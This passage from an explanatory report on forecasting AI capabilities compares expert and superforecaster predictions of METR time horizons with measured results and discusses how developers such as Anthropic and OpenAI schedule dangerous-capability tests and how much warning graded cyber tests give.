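Forecasters can also use judgement instead of a formula. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best published value was 1.5 hours.

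| | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Best published value, 20 April | 1.5 hours |
| Public's median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3 hours |
| Experts' median forecast | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 3.5 hours |
| METR's value for Claude Mythos Preview, published 8 May | 3.1 hours |

Less than three weeks into the survey, the measured value had passed the public's forecast and covered 84% of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. Extending METR's trend of doubling every 4.2 months would have given about 6 hours by the end of December. The question stays open until then, but stronger models have come out since May, so the median forecasts are probably too low.

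The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the surprise was partly about a result that METR hadn't yet published. METR had tested Mythos Preview in March, and Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened. But the survey ran until 11 May, so anyone who answered in its last few days could have known the new value.

The panel's longer-range forecasts are further from the trend. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030. The median superforecaster chose 2028, and the public 2037. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May, and if it doubled every 4.2 months, it would reach 8 hours before the end of 2026. The median expert's forecast would then be several years too late, on a question about software skills that overlap with cyber ability.

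Individual forecasters also estimated Mythos Preview's 50% horizon before METR published it. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared 19 models' general capability scores with their METR horizons and predicted 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours and extrapolated to 87 hours. METR's result fits Donahue's estimate much better, but its tasks are too short to rule out a value well above 16 hours. Both estimates used Mythos Preview's scores on other tests, so neither was a forecast of a model that didn't exist yet.

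Results like these are too few to show whose forecasts deserve trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, found that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction.

### Testing at intervals

Developers mostly test for dangerous abilities instead of forecasting them. They repeat the tests at intervals and set thresholds beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a preliminary assessment of each model to determine whether a comprehensive one was due. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion, a comprehensive assessment was due if six months had passed since the last one or if *effective compute* had grown more than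 fourfold.

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional compute, so doubling both the compute and the efficiency of the algorithms is a fourfold increase. Snell and colleagues' finetuning forecasts also extended about a factor of four ahead, so in principle such a forecast could have covered the interval between two assessments.

The rule depended on abilities growing fairly smoothly. In October 2024, Anthropic said it had extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also admitted that it hadn't designed the tests in one domain to provide the safety margin in its policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. It couldn't predict such a margin confidently with its techniques, so it had used rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said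 quantitative predictions might become necessary.

Anthropic has probably dropped the fourfold rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, has no chapter on preliminary and comprehensive assessments, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, doesn't bring it back. Both versions rely on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes its models' abilities, how they could cause harm and the safeguards in place. In the newer version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

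Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Under the July policy, one way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. The frequent false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a doubling is hard to confirm quickly.

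OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated the model as High in cyber ability, as a precaution. High is a risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and models at that level need safeguards before release. The next level, Critical, covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Those models also need safeguards during development, so testing only finished models would be too late.

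Some abilities are too slow to test often. To find out how much a model helps people cause harm, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't, on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that such trials can take months, while new models appear much faster. They measure the effect as a ratio:

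uplift = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

One proposal is to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, using a regression fitted to trials with older models. Developers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high.

This would fill the gaps between trials, but it assumes that the relationship between benchmarks and harm stays the same from one model to the next. It would also have trouble with new abilities. If some people can do a task with the model and nobody can without it, the ratio is infinite, and an ordinary regression can't be fitted to it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that calls for the highest scrutiny.

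### How much warning graded tests give

The argument against testing models at intervals is that nobody knows what interval is safe if abilities can jump. At AISI's February rate, the cyber time horizon would grow about 2.4-fold in six months and 1.6-fold in three. A developer could allow for that growth by acting while a model was still well below the dangerous level. But the next two models exceeded the trend by an amount AISI couldn't measure, so nobody knows whether such a margin would have been enough.

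Tests can also miss abilities a model already has. Anthropic found that some of its tests before October 2024 had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of Anthropic's staff said the models could do significantly more than the tests had shown, but were so far below the thresholds that it didn't matter. That defence gets weaker as models approach the thresholds. Someone in the same discussion complained that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, which set no firm limit on the interval.

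Defenders of interval testing can reply that complex abilities seldom arrive all at once. An attack on a network combines many skills, and tests that give credit for each skill show progress long before a model can carry out the whole attack. AISI, for example, tests models on separate hacking challenges. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. METR's best published 80% horizon roughly doubled between April and May 2026, an increase that a 2.4-fold margin would have covered.

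The cyber results support this reply only in part. By early 2026, graded tests had shown that models were getting close to a complete attack, which gave developers time to prepare if they were willing to act on partial success. Any developer waiting for the first complete attack would have had no warning, because every model before Mythos Preview scored zero on that measure.

Graded tests also need tasks that are too hard for the best models. Both AISI and METR ran short of these in the spring of 2026. AISI says it is building harder networks, including some with active defenders. But if every model scores zero on a new test, the scores show no trend from which to predict later gains.

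How well interval testing works may therefore depend on the ability. Programs can score most hacking tests automatically, so a developer can run them on every checkpoint as well as on finished models. This would catch changes like the one AISI saw between two versions of Mythos Preview. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent monitoring like this, both to detect breaks in a trend and to extend it. Frequent testing is much less practical for biological weapons, where a proper test needs human volunteers and may take longer than the interval between two models.
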